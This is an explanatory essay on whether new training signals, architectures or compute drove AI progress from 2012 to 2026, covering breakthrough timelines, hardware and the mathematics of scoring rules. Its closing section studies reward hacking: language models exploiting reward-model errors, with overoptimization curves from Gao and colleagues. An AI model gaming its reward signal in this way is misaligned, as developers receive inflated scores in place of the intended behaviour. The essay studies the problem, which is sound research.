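# Training signals or architecture: what has driven progress in frontier AI

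## The claim, the rival accounts and the terms

Between 2012 and 2026, artificial intelligence went from labelling photographs to writing software and solving olympiad mathematics problems, and researchers disagree about what drove the change. Some credit new training signals. A training signal is the information used during training to judge a model's output, such as the correct label for a photograph, the actual next word of a web page, a person's preference for one answer over another, or whether a program passes a test. Others credit architecture, meaning the structure of a network's computation, and above all the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Still others credit compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The answer affects whether we should expect further progress to depend mainly on finding new training signals or on the chips and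 electricity that supply compute.

The researcher Jack Morris made the case for signals in a 2025 essay, which Freethink republished as *There are no new ideas in AI*. Morris counts four breakthroughs on the way to current language models: deep neural networks for image recognition, transformer language models, training on human feedback, and reasoning models. He argues that none of them needed a new idea. Cross-entropy, the penalty that language models minimise when they learn to predict text, goes back to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s. Policy-gradient methods for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and a reward strengthens whatever worked, existed by 1992. He credits each breakthrough to a new source of material to learn from. The image network AlexNet made it possible to learn from ImageNet, a large database of labelled pictures. Transformers did the same for the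 text of the web, human feedback added people's judgements of good writing, and reasoning models added verifiers, programs such as calculators and compilers that can check an answer automatically.

Morris then imagines the history of AI without these inventions. Another network might have worked on ImageNet, and without the transformer, researchers might have settled for LSTMs or state-space models. LSTMs are an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time and carries a memory forward, and state-space models are a newer kind that also carries a running state. As evidence, Morris cites a team that spent about a year adjusting a state-space model until it performed about as well as a transformer on the same data. Morris infers that each dataset limits how much any model can learn from it.

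That inference is weaker than it looks. Morris does not name the experiment, but the description fits *Pretraining Without Attention* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2022). When the researchers replaced only the transformer's attention step with a state-space step, the average score on a standard set of language tests fell from 83.3 to 77.2. The score returned to 83.3 only after they added gating, a multiplication that lets one part of the network turn another up or down. So the two designs performed differently on identical data until the researchers improved the weaker one. A tie between two architectures also does not prove that there is a ceiling, since a third might beat both.

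In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Andrej Karpathy (2025) offers a reason why some training signals improve a model more than others. The older stages after pretraining, imitation of worked examples and training on human feedback, were short and used little compute. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a verifier supplies the reward. Karpathy calls these rewards "objective (non-gameable)", meaning that a model cannot score well on them without doing what they are meant to measure, so a laboratory can optimise against them for much longer. Karpathy attributes most of the capability progress of 2025 to these longer runs, though how far verifiers resist gaming is disputed. There is also some tension with Morris's list, since one of its four breakthroughs is human feedback, which Karpathy counts among the short stages.

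### How a model is trained

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. A large language model has billions of them, and they start out random. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the network is given a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, which is 0.69 for a probability of one half, 4.6 for one in a hundred, and zero for certainty. The average of these penalties is the loss. An optimizer calculates which way to move each parameter to lower the loss and moves it slightly, then the process repeats with the next batch of text.

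Later stages keep this machinery and change the signal. In training from human feedback, people judge which of two answers is better, and these judgments are called preference comparisons. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In RLVR, the model attempts a mathematics or coding problem many times, the verifier marks each attempt, and the optimizer makes the successful attempts more probable.

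The architecture is the shape of the formula, which determines which parts of the input can influence which parts of the output, and through what operations. The objective is the quantity that the optimizer minimizes or maximizes, such as loss or reward. Data are the texts, images or problems that the model is trained on; in pretraining, the body of text is called the corpus. Architecture, optimizer, initial values and training settings together make up the model recipe. Compute is the total number of operations used in training. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 operations.

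The training signal depends on both the objective and the data. In pretraining, the text itself supplies the signal, because it already contains the next word the model has to predict. In reinforcement learning, the data contain only questions, so the assessment of the answers has to come from another source. The term "training signal" covers both the data sources Morris writes about and the reward functions Karpathy writes about.

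### Four claims under one heading

People who say that signals drive progress may mean any of the following:

1. Each leap in capability coincided with the first large-scale use of a new kind of signal.
2. The signals that worked were the ones that resisted gaming.
3. Architectures are largely interchangeable if they train on the same data.
4. Most of the measured gain comes from signals or data.

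One can accept the claim about timing and reject everything below it on the list. It is the easiest claim to establish but the weakest evidence about causes, because architectures and computers were improving in the same years. A comparable leap without a change in training signal would count against it, as would a new signal that laboratories used at scale with little effect. The claim also risks circularity, because anyone who picks the breakthroughs afterwards can pick the ones that fit. Morris admits that reducing the history to four breakthroughs takes a little squinting.

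A signal that models gamed freely but that still produced a large advance would count against the claim about gaming, as would one that resisted gaming but produced no progress. Verifiers also have other properties that could explain their success. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), by the AI researcher Jason Wei, proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and lists five properties that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the verdict closely tracks the quality of the solution, and solutions can be ranked by quality. Close tracking is the property nearest to resistance to gaming, while speed and parallel checking reduce the time that checking takes. If a fast signal with known loopholes trained models as well as an equally fast one without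 them, speed would explain the success better than resistance to gaming.

The interchangeability claim has a weak and a strong version. James Betker (2023) stated it most boldly in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset*. After almost a year of training generative models at OpenAI, Betker concluded that models trained on the same dataset converge to the same point if they have enough parameters and training time, whatever their architecture, settings or optimizer. Betker added that everything else is a means of delivering compute efficiently to that dataset. When compute costs money, that efficiency is a large exception to interchangeability.

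*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on the weak version. It examined how loss on general text relates to loss on downstream tests across more than 6,000 saved checkpoints, and compared transformers with Mamba, a state-space model. Changing the corpus shifted the relation substantially, while changing the architecture hardly affected it. Two models with equal loss on the same corpus should therefore do about equally well on the tests. This finding does not establish how much compute each model needs to reach that loss, and the strong version, interchangeability at equal compute, depends on that. Two architectures with the same corpus and the same loss but plainly different abilities would be evidence against the weak version. A compute gap that persists after equal tuning effort would refute the strong version, especially if the gap grows with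 model size.

The claim about shares of the gain is hard to test with the usual estimates of progress. As *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains, analysts usually estimate algorithmic progress as a residual, much as economists estimate productivity growth: they take the rise in capability, subtract what extra training compute accounts for, and credit algorithms with the remainder. That remainder includes gains from both better data and better architectures. A newsletter post from the research group Epoch AI therefore uses the term "software progress" instead, and suggests that better data may account for most of it, though its author is not convinced that the numbers support this. A breakdown would refute the claim if it showed that changes of architecture, on fixed data, explained most of the remainder, or that compute left little remainder to explain.

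### The two rivals

According to the architectural account, web text already existed and the transformer made it usable. An LSTM processes words one at a time, whereas a transformer's attention step relates all the words of a passage at once, which suits chips that do many operations in parallel. Researchers had pretrained recurrent networks, the family that includes LSTMs, on large bodies of text before BERT, Google's transformer of 2018. According to Wang and colleagues, the accuracy of those networks did not improve with data or compute as well as the transformers' did, and the gap remained even after others applied the best transformer-era practices to them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a fairly easy target for loss, and 29 times as much to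 reach a harder one. The models had fewer than 30 million parameters, so applying these ratios to commercial models is extrapolation. Even Morris concedes a good part of this account, writing that transformers "unlocked" training on the internet. The account's weak point is the later success of state-space models. If several designs can exploit web text, the credit goes to a class of architectures that scale well, of which the transformer was the first.

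*The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by the reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton (2019), is the classic statement of the compute account. Sutton concluded from 70 years of research that general methods which exploit computation win in the end, by a large margin, because the cost of computation keeps falling. Chess researchers had tried to build in human understanding of the game, but massive search beat the world champion in 1997. Go followed the same course 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems that contained expert knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Sutton was arguing against hand-built knowledge, and the essay never sets compute against training signals. Its Go example includes self-play, where the result of each game is a signal that takes only compute to produce. Language models fit the lesson only partly. When the podcaster Dwarkesh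 Patel raised this in *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton replied that they use massive computation but also put in lots of human knowledge, and he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. A clean test would raise only the compute and keep the signal and the recipe fixed. If capability still made its next leap, the compute account would be right. Large gains at constant compute would be evidence against it, and Epoch AI notes that capabilities recently rose over a year in which training compute grew little.

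### New signals and better data

A new kind of training signal is a source of supervision that nobody had used at scale before. Much of the evidence that people cite for new signals concerns more or cleaner data from a source already in use, which does not qualify, however much it helps. To tell whether a signal is new, we can ask what decides whether the model's output was good. Four common practices make this test hard to apply.

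Filtered web text is the simplest case. A laboratory throws out spam and duplicates and keeps, say, textbooks and clear explanations. The model is still trained to predict the next word that a person wrote, so filtering improves the data without changing the kind of training signal. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), a survey of improvements made after pretraining, estimates that extra training on a carefully cleaned science and mathematics corpus was worth more than a 67-fold increase in training compute on mathematics benchmarks, and about a fivefold increase on broader science and engineering ones. Gains of that size support the claim that data matter, but not the claim that leaps need new signals.

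Synthetic data, meaning text written by a model, may or may not count as a new signal. If one model rewrites web pages in a tidier style and another learns to predict the result, the training data still derives from human text. Davidson and colleagues also describe a method in which models write programming puzzles and solutions, a computer runs the solutions, and the models then train on the correct ones. Although the last step is ordinary next-word prediction, this method counts as a new signal because running the code serves as a verifier that determines which solutions the models train on.

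In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation uses less compute to pass on what the teacher learned from text, preferences or verifiers, so it explains how a second model catches up better than it explains how the first one got ahead. One could still call the teacher's output a new signal, because its full set of probabilities is richer than a single correct word.

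Reinforcement-learning environments are sets of tasks in which a model can act and receive a reward, such as a software repository with a bug and a test suite. Wei treats the ability to verify solutions as equivalent to the ability to create such an environment. The first large-scale training on verifiers introduced a new kind of signal, while a thousand more coding environments add data of the same kind, just as a thousand more websites add web text. This distinction is less clear when a model grades work that no program can check, because the reward is then closer to a preference comparison than to a test.

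### Compute-equivalent gain

To compare a cleaner corpus with a new architecture, researchers convert the benefit of each into compute. If recipe A needs 10 units of compute to reach a certain score and recipe B needs 2, B's compute-equivalent gain over A is 5×. Davidson and colleagues define this gain by comparing two models trained with the same compute C, one with the improvement and one without. They then estimate the compute C′ that would be needed to match the better performance without the improvement. The gain is C′/C.

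The gain depends on the benchmark. In the same survey, InstructGPT, the OpenAI model trained on human demonstrations and preferences, has a gain above 3,900× for following instructions, above 130× on some other language benchmarks, and none on many others. A 5× gain on one benchmark therefore does not make an improvement as useful overall as five times the compute, which tends to help across tasks.

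The size of a gain also depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain as a function f(C), where the new method needs compute C/f(C) to match the old method with compute C. If f is constant, the improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. If f rises with C, the gain is scale-dependent, as with the transformer's widening lead over the LSTM, and the effect of a growing compute budget can be mistaken for a series of new inventions. Separate gains also don't simply multiply. The individual improvements that the group tested implied a combined gain of 21.7× over the LSTM, but the group measured 7.9× when it combined them all.

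The measure works least well for new kinds of training signal. If recipe A never reaches the score at any budget, the formula has no value for C′. Loss on ordinary web text may show little of what a model learned from a verifier. Human preferences and verifiers have most of their effect after pretraining, and public compute figures for that stage are too sparse for Epoch AI to estimate a reliable trend.

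## The sequence of breakthroughs since 2012

We can test whether each leap in capability came with a new training signal by dating everything the leap needed and seeing what arrived last. If the learning method was decades old and the data was only a year or two old, researchers seem to have been waiting for the data.

In *Datasets Over Algorithms*, a short 2016 essay for the website Edge, the scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross took six of the most publicised AI advances of the previous thirty years and worked out how old the key algorithm and the key dataset were at the time of each.

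| Advance | Year | Key algorithm | Its age in years | Key dataset | Its age in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level recognition of spontaneous speech | 1994 | Hidden Markov model | 10 | Spoken Wall Street Journal articles and other texts | 3 |
| Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess | 1997 | NegaScout search | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation into English | 2005 | Statistical machine translation | 17 | 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news pages | 0 |
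| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show Jeopardy! | 2011 | Mixture of experts | 20 | 8.6 million documents, from Wikipedia and elsewhere | 1 |
| GoogLeNet classifies objects almost as well as people | 2014 | Convolutional neural network | 25 | ImageNet | 4 |
| DeepMind's software matches people at 29 Atari games | 2015 | Q-learning | 23 | Arcade Learning Environment | 2 |
| Average | | | 18.2 | | 2.7 |

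Wissner-Gross inferred that datasets may have been the limiting factor, and that the algorithms behind breakthroughs are often published before a good enough dataset exists.

The gap is large, but six cases are very few, and he picked them for their fame, which excludes any dataset that led nowhere. The dating also favours his conclusion. Five of the six algorithms are "variants" of older ones, and he dates them by the older versions, but he dates Watson's documents by their latest update. If we dated GoogLeNet by its own design, its algorithm would have no lag. Causation may also run the other way, since researchers have more reason to assemble a dataset once a problem looks solvable. The table also omits computing power, although Sutton credits the same chess victory to massive search.

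For Morris's four breakthroughs, the test can be made fuller by dating the learning idea, the architecture, the data or signal, and the compute separately. The compute dates are rough because they mark when the compute became affordable, which depends on the buyer's budget.

| Breakthrough | Learning idea | Architecture | Data or signal | Affordable compute | Last to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
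| Image recognition, 2012 | Backpropagation, 1963–1988 | Convolutional network, 1982–1989 | ImageNet, 2009 | Graphics chips, mid-2000s | ImageNet, narrowly |
| Language pretraining, 2018–2020 | Next-word pretraining for other tasks, by 2015 | Transformer, 2017 | Web text, in large-scale use by 2005 | Large clusters of AI chips, about 2018–2020 | Transformer, then compute |
| Human feedback, 2017–2022 | Reward learned from comparisons, 2017 | Transformer, 2017 | Comparisons of model-written text, 2019 | Small next to pretraining | A capable pretrained model, 2020 |
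| Reasoning models, 2024–2025 | Policy gradients, 1992 | Transformer, 2017 | Compilers and test suites, decades old | About 2023–2024 | A capable pretrained model and compute |

### ImageNet and the graphics chip

Image recognition best supports the signal account. Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) traces backpropagation, which calculates how each parameter should change, to 1963, with reinventions in 1976 and 1988. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small pattern detectors across a picture, date to 1982, and researchers were training them with backpropagation by 1989. The AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* dates ImageNet to 2009.

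Researchers began training neural networks in the mid-2000s on graphics processing units (GPUs), which had been designed for video games and film. By the end of the decade, Geoffrey Hinton's students in Toronto were using them for image recognition, according to the Computer History Museum's *CHM Makes AlexNet Source Code Available to the Public*. One of them, Alex Krizhevsky, had already written GPU code for a convolutional network and trained it on CIFAR-10, a much smaller image dataset than ImageNet. The museum's *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* says that to create AlexNet, Krizhevsky extended this code to run on several GPUs, retrained the network on ImageNet using two graphics cards in his bedroom at his parents' house, and kept adjusting it for a year. Convolutional networks and GPU training therefore both worked before Krizhevsky turned to ImageNet, but they had not transformed the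 field when used with the smaller dataset.

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes AlexNet, a network trained on 1.3 million labelled images in 1,000 classes. For 18.9% of the test images, the right label was not among AlexNet's five best guesses, which was considerably better than the previous best result on that data. Other researchers had the same images, so ImageNet alone hadn't produced the improvement. It also took a large convolutional network and the chips to train it. Hooker gives an example of how much the chips mattered. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 conventional processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two such cores and four GPUs.

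### The hardware lottery

Hooker's essay is mainly about the three decades in which most of the components of neural networks existed but the approach made little progress. She calls it a hardware lottery when a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, and not because it is better than the alternatives. For a long time, the available hardware suited neural networks poorly. They consist largely of matrix multiplications, which need a lot of data at once, while a conventional processor fetches data from memory along a single channel. Engineers built specialised machines in the 1980s and 1990s, but most of these favoured logic programming, the dominant style of AI at the time. The few that suited neural networks cost too much to keep improving without a consumer market, which video games later provided for GPUs.

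Hooker's idea supports the compute account because it explains how a good method can go unused for thirty years until suitable hardware exists. It could count for or against the architectural account, because it suggests that an architecture may succeed by suiting the available chips. Hooker's example is the capsule network, which was designed to fix some weaknesses of convolutional networks. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) similarly warns that hardware makers now optimise for transformers, and that this may hold back text diffusion models, which refine a whole passage over several steps, even if they would be better in the long run.

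Researchers also influence the hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that they help create a market for chips that aren't yet common by writing algorithms for them. Hooker observes that chip makers prefer to optimise for older models with proven commercial uses. Today's chips therefore suit the transformer partly because the transformer succeeded, and this fit may account for part of its cost advantage over other designs.

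### Pretraining before and after the transformer

Google's 2005 translation system used 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news text, about six times as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. This entry in Wissner-Gross's table contradicts Morris, who dates the first large-scale use of web text to the transformer. Between the two systems, the kind of model changed, and so did the amount it could learn from the text.

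Pretraining a network on plain text and then adapting it to another task is also older than the transformer. In *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, Dai and Le (2015) pretrained one LSTM to predict the next word and another to read a document and reproduce it, then trained each further on labelled examples. When classifying film reviews as positive or negative, an LSTM with randomly initialised parameters got 13.5% wrong, while one pretrained to reproduce documents got 7.24% wrong, slightly better than the previous record. Next-word prediction helped almost as much. More raw text also helped. On a smaller set of reviews, pretraining on 7.9 million Amazon film reviews cut the error from 20.3% to 16.7%. A year later, *Unsupervised Pretraining for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2016) applied next-word pretraining to both halves of a type of recurrent network used for translation.

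Two further LSTM systems appeared in early 2018, a few months before OpenAI's first GPT model and Google's BERT. In *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, Howard and Ruder (2018) introduced ULMFiT, a plain three-layer LSTM with no attention. They trained it first on 103 million words of Wikipedia, then on text from the target task, and finally on the labelled examples. It beat the best earlier systems on six text classification datasets, with 18–24% fewer errors on most of them. In one test, with 100 labelled examples and 50,000 unlabelled ones, it matched a model trained from scratch on 100 times as much labelled data.

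*Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) introduced ELMo, from the Allen Institute for AI. The researchers trained LSTMs to predict text forwards and backwards on about 30 million sentences, then fed the networks' internal states into existing systems for six language tasks. All six systems set new records. On SQuAD, a test of answering questions about Wikipedia passages, the score rose from 81.1 to 85.8. Since ELMo and ULMFiT both used LSTMs rather than transformers, their gains are good evidence that pretraining itself was valuable.

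Howard and Ruder also argued that the idea of pretraining was already available but took so long to catch on because nobody knew how to adapt a pretrained language model without it overfitting small datasets or forgetting what it had learned. Their remedies were optimizer settings, such as smaller learning rates for the lower layers and a schedule that unfreezes the network one layer at a time. This improvement in the model recipe fits none of the four columns, and by their account it arrived last.

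GPT-1 also fits Morris's account poorly. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained it on more than 7,000 unpublished books, not web text, and described the corpus as about the same size as ELMo's. GPT-1 still learned by predicting the next word, yet it scored 72.8 on GLUE, a collection of language tests, compared with 64.8 for a system built on ELMo. The transformer should not get credit for the whole difference, because the books kept long passages intact while the sentences in ELMo's corpus were shuffled. OpenAI also adapted the entire network to each task, whereas ELMo supplied inputs to a separate network. OpenAI's test of an LSTM in place of the transformer is a cleaner comparison. Still, the step from ELMo to GPT-1 required neither a new kind of training signal nor a larger corpus.

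Web text did become the main source soon afterwards, with GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, and this shift provides the best argument for the architectural account. An LSTM reads one word at a time, so a 1,000-word passage takes 1,000 sequential steps, however many processors are free. In *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues measure this constraint by the minimum number of operations a layer must do in sequence. That number grows in proportion to the passage's length in a recurrent layer, such as an LSTM, but stays constant in an attention layer. An LSTM can make up for some of the difference by processing many passages in parallel, but memory limits how many it can process at once, especially when they are long.

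The smaller of the two transformers in the paper took 12 hours to train on eight GPUs. It scored 27.3 on a standard test of English-to-German translation, which measures overlap with human translations. A leading Google system built on recurrent networks scored 24.6 and took about seven times as many operations to train. The larger transformer scored 28.4. In *Transformer*, Google's announcement of the design, Uszkoreit (2017) reported that it trained up to ten times faster, and attributed part of the speed-up to a better fit with GPUs and TPUs. The transformer thus benefited from what Hooker calls the hardware lottery, in which ideas succeed because they suit the available hardware.

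A few months earlier, in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) had trained an LSTM on 82 million Amazon reviews, about 38 billion characters. A single pass took roughly a month on four GPUs. The network learned enough to set a record on one sentiment test, and one of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was positive. OpenAI could have bought more GPUs and continued with LSTMs. But if an LSTM needs several times more compute per pass than a transformer, and the gap widens with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found in small models, then the architecture determines how much of the web a laboratory can train on. In this sense the transformer made it practical to use a training signal that had been available for years. Judged by what arrived last, the progress from language pretraining should be credited to architecture and compute.

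### Human feedback and reasoning models

Training on human feedback dates from 2017, when Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which was better. They used the answers to train a reward model, which then supplied the system's reward. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. OpenAI applied the method to GPT-2 in 2019 and to a model that summarised text in 2020. Its InstructGPT paper, which Morris says is to his knowledge the origin of the method, came out in 2022.

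Preference comparisons were available as a training signal by 2017, but the breakthrough came only once there was a language model whose answers were worth comparing, and GPT-3 dates from 2020. This delay suggests that the comparisons were not the missing ingredient. Human judgements are also hard to date as a resource. A laboratory could have paid people to compare two paragraphs in 1995 if it had had a program that could write them. The date when researchers began collecting these judgements therefore mostly reflects when they thought the judgements would be useful.

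The problem is worse with reasoning models. OpenAI released o1 in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. By then, both policy-gradient methods and the verifiers that Morris names were decades old. Game-playing programs had also already used reinforcement learning against an automatic check at scale, with rewards that came from the rules of the game. Betker (2025), in *The Paradigm*, lists AlphaGo, AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which played Go, StarCraft and Dota 2, among systems that first learned from large amounts of data and then improved by reinforcement learning. Betker thinks the change in 2024 was that laboratories applied such training to general problems, like mathematics and programming, instead of to one game.

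The delay probably occurred because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what sometimes works. If a model never solves a problem, every attempt scores zero, which gives the optimizer no basis for favoring one attempt over another. Verifiers therefore became useful for hard mathematics once pretraining had produced models that got some of the answers right and laboratories could afford many long attempts at each problem. If the signal's arrival means its first large-scale use on a language model, then it did come last, but only by definition, because that use was the breakthrough.

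### Reading causes from dates

Hooker borrows from the opening of *Anna Karenina* the principle that success needs many things to go right, so any one failure is enough to prevent it. If a breakthrough depends on four ingredients, the last to arrive determines when it happens, but it need not have contributed more than the others. If someone had assembled ImageNet in 1995, GPUs would have arrived last, and by the same test compute would have received the credit for AlexNet, even though the network would have learned from the same pictures in the same way.

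The order in which ingredients arrived is more useful for ruling out explanations than for dividing credit. An ingredient that was available for decades without a breakthrough was clearly not enough by itself. This is true of backpropagation, and also of web text and compilers, which counts against the view that only data matters. The dates don't show how much each ingredient contributed to a leap that needed several together, and they are of little use when several ingredients changed at once. Between 2017 and 2020, for example, the leading laboratories changed the architecture and the corpus, and greatly increased model size and spending on chips.

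No one can rerun the history with one ingredient removed. Morris may be right that other designs would have taken the place of AlexNet and the transformer if those had never been invented, but it is equally easy to suppose that without ImageNet someone would have labelled another million pictures. Hooker concedes that it is similarly hard to model whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different chips.

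The choice of milestones also adds bias. Wissner-Gross and Morris both argue that data come first, but the only dataset their lists clearly share is ImageNet, which Wissner-Gross pairs with GoogLeNet and Morris with AlexNet. Betker's list has only chatbots in common with Morris's. Morris leaves out AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without any human games, and AlphaFold 2, which predicted the shapes of proteins from public archives that biologists had been filling for decades. Newly available data does not easily explain either one. Fame is also a poor guide to a model's merit. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) argues that once a class of models gains recognition, its results improve because more researchers work on it and tune it, and people then mistake its popularity for superiority.

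Morris makes a prediction, which avoids the problem of hindsight. He expects the next breakthrough to come from a data source that nobody has properly used yet, and suggests video, since people upload about 500 hours of it to YouTube every minute. He says Google will train on it as soon as models are efficient enough or computers are powerful enough. On this forecast, the data already exist, and the breakthrough depends on a better architecture or more compute.

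## Whether the training signals can be gamed

According to Karpathy, laboratories could run reinforcement learning for so long in 2025 because models cannot game a verifier. If resistance to gaming explains which signals produced large advances, next-word prediction and any other signal behind a breakthrough should also be hard to game. The mathematics largely supports this for next-word prediction. But preference comparisons are easy to game, and verifiers are easier to game than Karpathy's description suggests.

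### Predicting text

Statisticians call the logarithmic penalty used in pretraining a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the lowest average penalty by stating the true probabilities. To see why, take an event that happens with probability p and a forecast of q. The penalty is −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't, so the average penalty is

L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

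If p is 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.611, and a forecast of 0.9 has an average loss of 0.765. The bolder forecast reduces the loss from 0.357 to 0.105 when the event happens, but increases it from 1.204 to 2.303 when it doesn't. An overly cautious forecast of 0.5 also does worse, with an average loss of 0.693. In general, the slope of L is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only where q equals p, and L rises as q moves away from p in either direction.

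Other penalties that look reasonable lack this property. Suppose the penalty were the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that didn't happen. The average penalty for the same event would be 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q, or 0.7 − 0.4q, which keeps falling as q rises. The best forecast would be complete certainty (q = 1), so a model could improve its score by exaggerating its confidence.

The result also holds for a choice among 100,000 tokens. The average loss is then the text's entropy, which is the loss even a perfect forecaster would have, plus the KL divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), summed over the possible tokens. The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities q are from the true probabilities p, and it is zero only when they match. In the example it is 0.765 − 0.611, or 0.154. The model can't reduce the entropy, because the text already exists and no prediction will change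 the next word. The fact that the text is fixed matters as much as the logarithm does. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model writes the answers that are scored, so training can search for whatever scores well.

The guarantee concerns the average over all the text that a source might produce, but training uses a finite sample. Suppose the event with probability 0.7 could occur ten times in the corpus and does so nine times, which has a 12% chance. On that sample, a forecast of 0.9 has an average loss of 0.325 and the true 0.7 has 0.441, so training favours the wrong forecast. On new text, the wrong forecast has an expected loss of 0.765, compared with 0.611 for the true one. In the extreme case, a model can drive its loss on a passage in the corpus to nearly zero by memorising it word for word. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*,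 note that such overfitting can be seen as a special case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Laboratories can check for overfitting by measuring loss on text kept out of the corpus, and a model is less able to overfit a huge corpus that it reads only once or twice.

A proper scoring rule doesn't control which clues a model uses. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes networks trained on labelled chest X-rays to detect pneumonia. The networks partly learned to recognise which hospital had taken the scan, because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans. At the original hospitals the clue did help predict the label, so an honest forecaster would have used it too.

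Finally, a model can predict text well and still be wrong. If 30% of the pages that contain a certain sentence complete it with a common mistake, the lowest loss comes from giving the mistake a probability of 30%, even if every expert knows it is wrong. Loss also gives no extra weight to the words that matter. It penalizes a model for preferring "big" to "large" in the same way as for getting a minus sign wrong in a proof. A model can hardly get a low loss on new text without predicting it well, but good prediction is only a proxy for truth or usefulness.

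### Preference comparisons

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a score for each answer into a probability that people will prefer one to the other. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the probability to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change the probabilities. An optimizer trains the reward model by adjusting the scores to minimise the negative logarithm of the probability given to the person's choice. This is the same proper scoring rule as in pretraining, so the reward model cannot lower its expected loss by misstating what people prefer.

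Reward model scores can be gamed once a language model is trained to maximize them. A reward model may predict people's choices well on the kinds of answers they have compared, and still give far too high a score to a few odd answers that people were never shown. These answers are rare at first, so they hardly affect the reward model's accuracy. But training reinforces high-scoring answers, so the language model learns to produce these odd answers often.

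Gao and colleagues measured how training signals are gamed. Because the experiment would have needed an impractical number of human judgements, they replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, which they called the gold model. It scored 100,000 pairs of answers, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair was labelled as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each small reward model and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

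They used two methods of optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks its favourite, with no further training. The other method was ordinary reinforcement learning. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small reward model's own score kept rising. To describe the curves, the researchers used the KL divergence to measure how far optimisation had moved the language model's outputs from where they started, and called its square root d. With the starting model's gold score set to zero, the gold score R followed

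best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d),

where α and β depend on the reward model. Roughly speaking, α sets how fast the answers improve at first, and β sets how soon gaming catches up. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, for example, the best result would come from choosing among about 150 answers, and it would take about 24 million answers to undo the whole gain. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and training can travel that far by simply continuing. The researchers guessed the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

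Random error in the reward model can't fully explain why the gold score falls instead of levelling off. If the reward model's score were the gold score plus independent noise of equal variance, some answers would score high by luck, and only half of each apparent gain would be real. The gold score would still rise, though. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers that differ from those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the reward model may score longer answers higher even when the extra length no longer helps.

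Larger reward models lowered β smoothly, so gaming set in later, and they produced better gold scores. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. Penalising the language model for moving away from its starting point had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. The comparison of reward model sizes is the most useful result for the thesis, because the language model and the number of comparisons stayed the same and the signal that was harder to game produced more improvement. However, the larger reward models were also more accurate in general, so the experiment can't separate the effect of resistance to gaming from that of accuracy.

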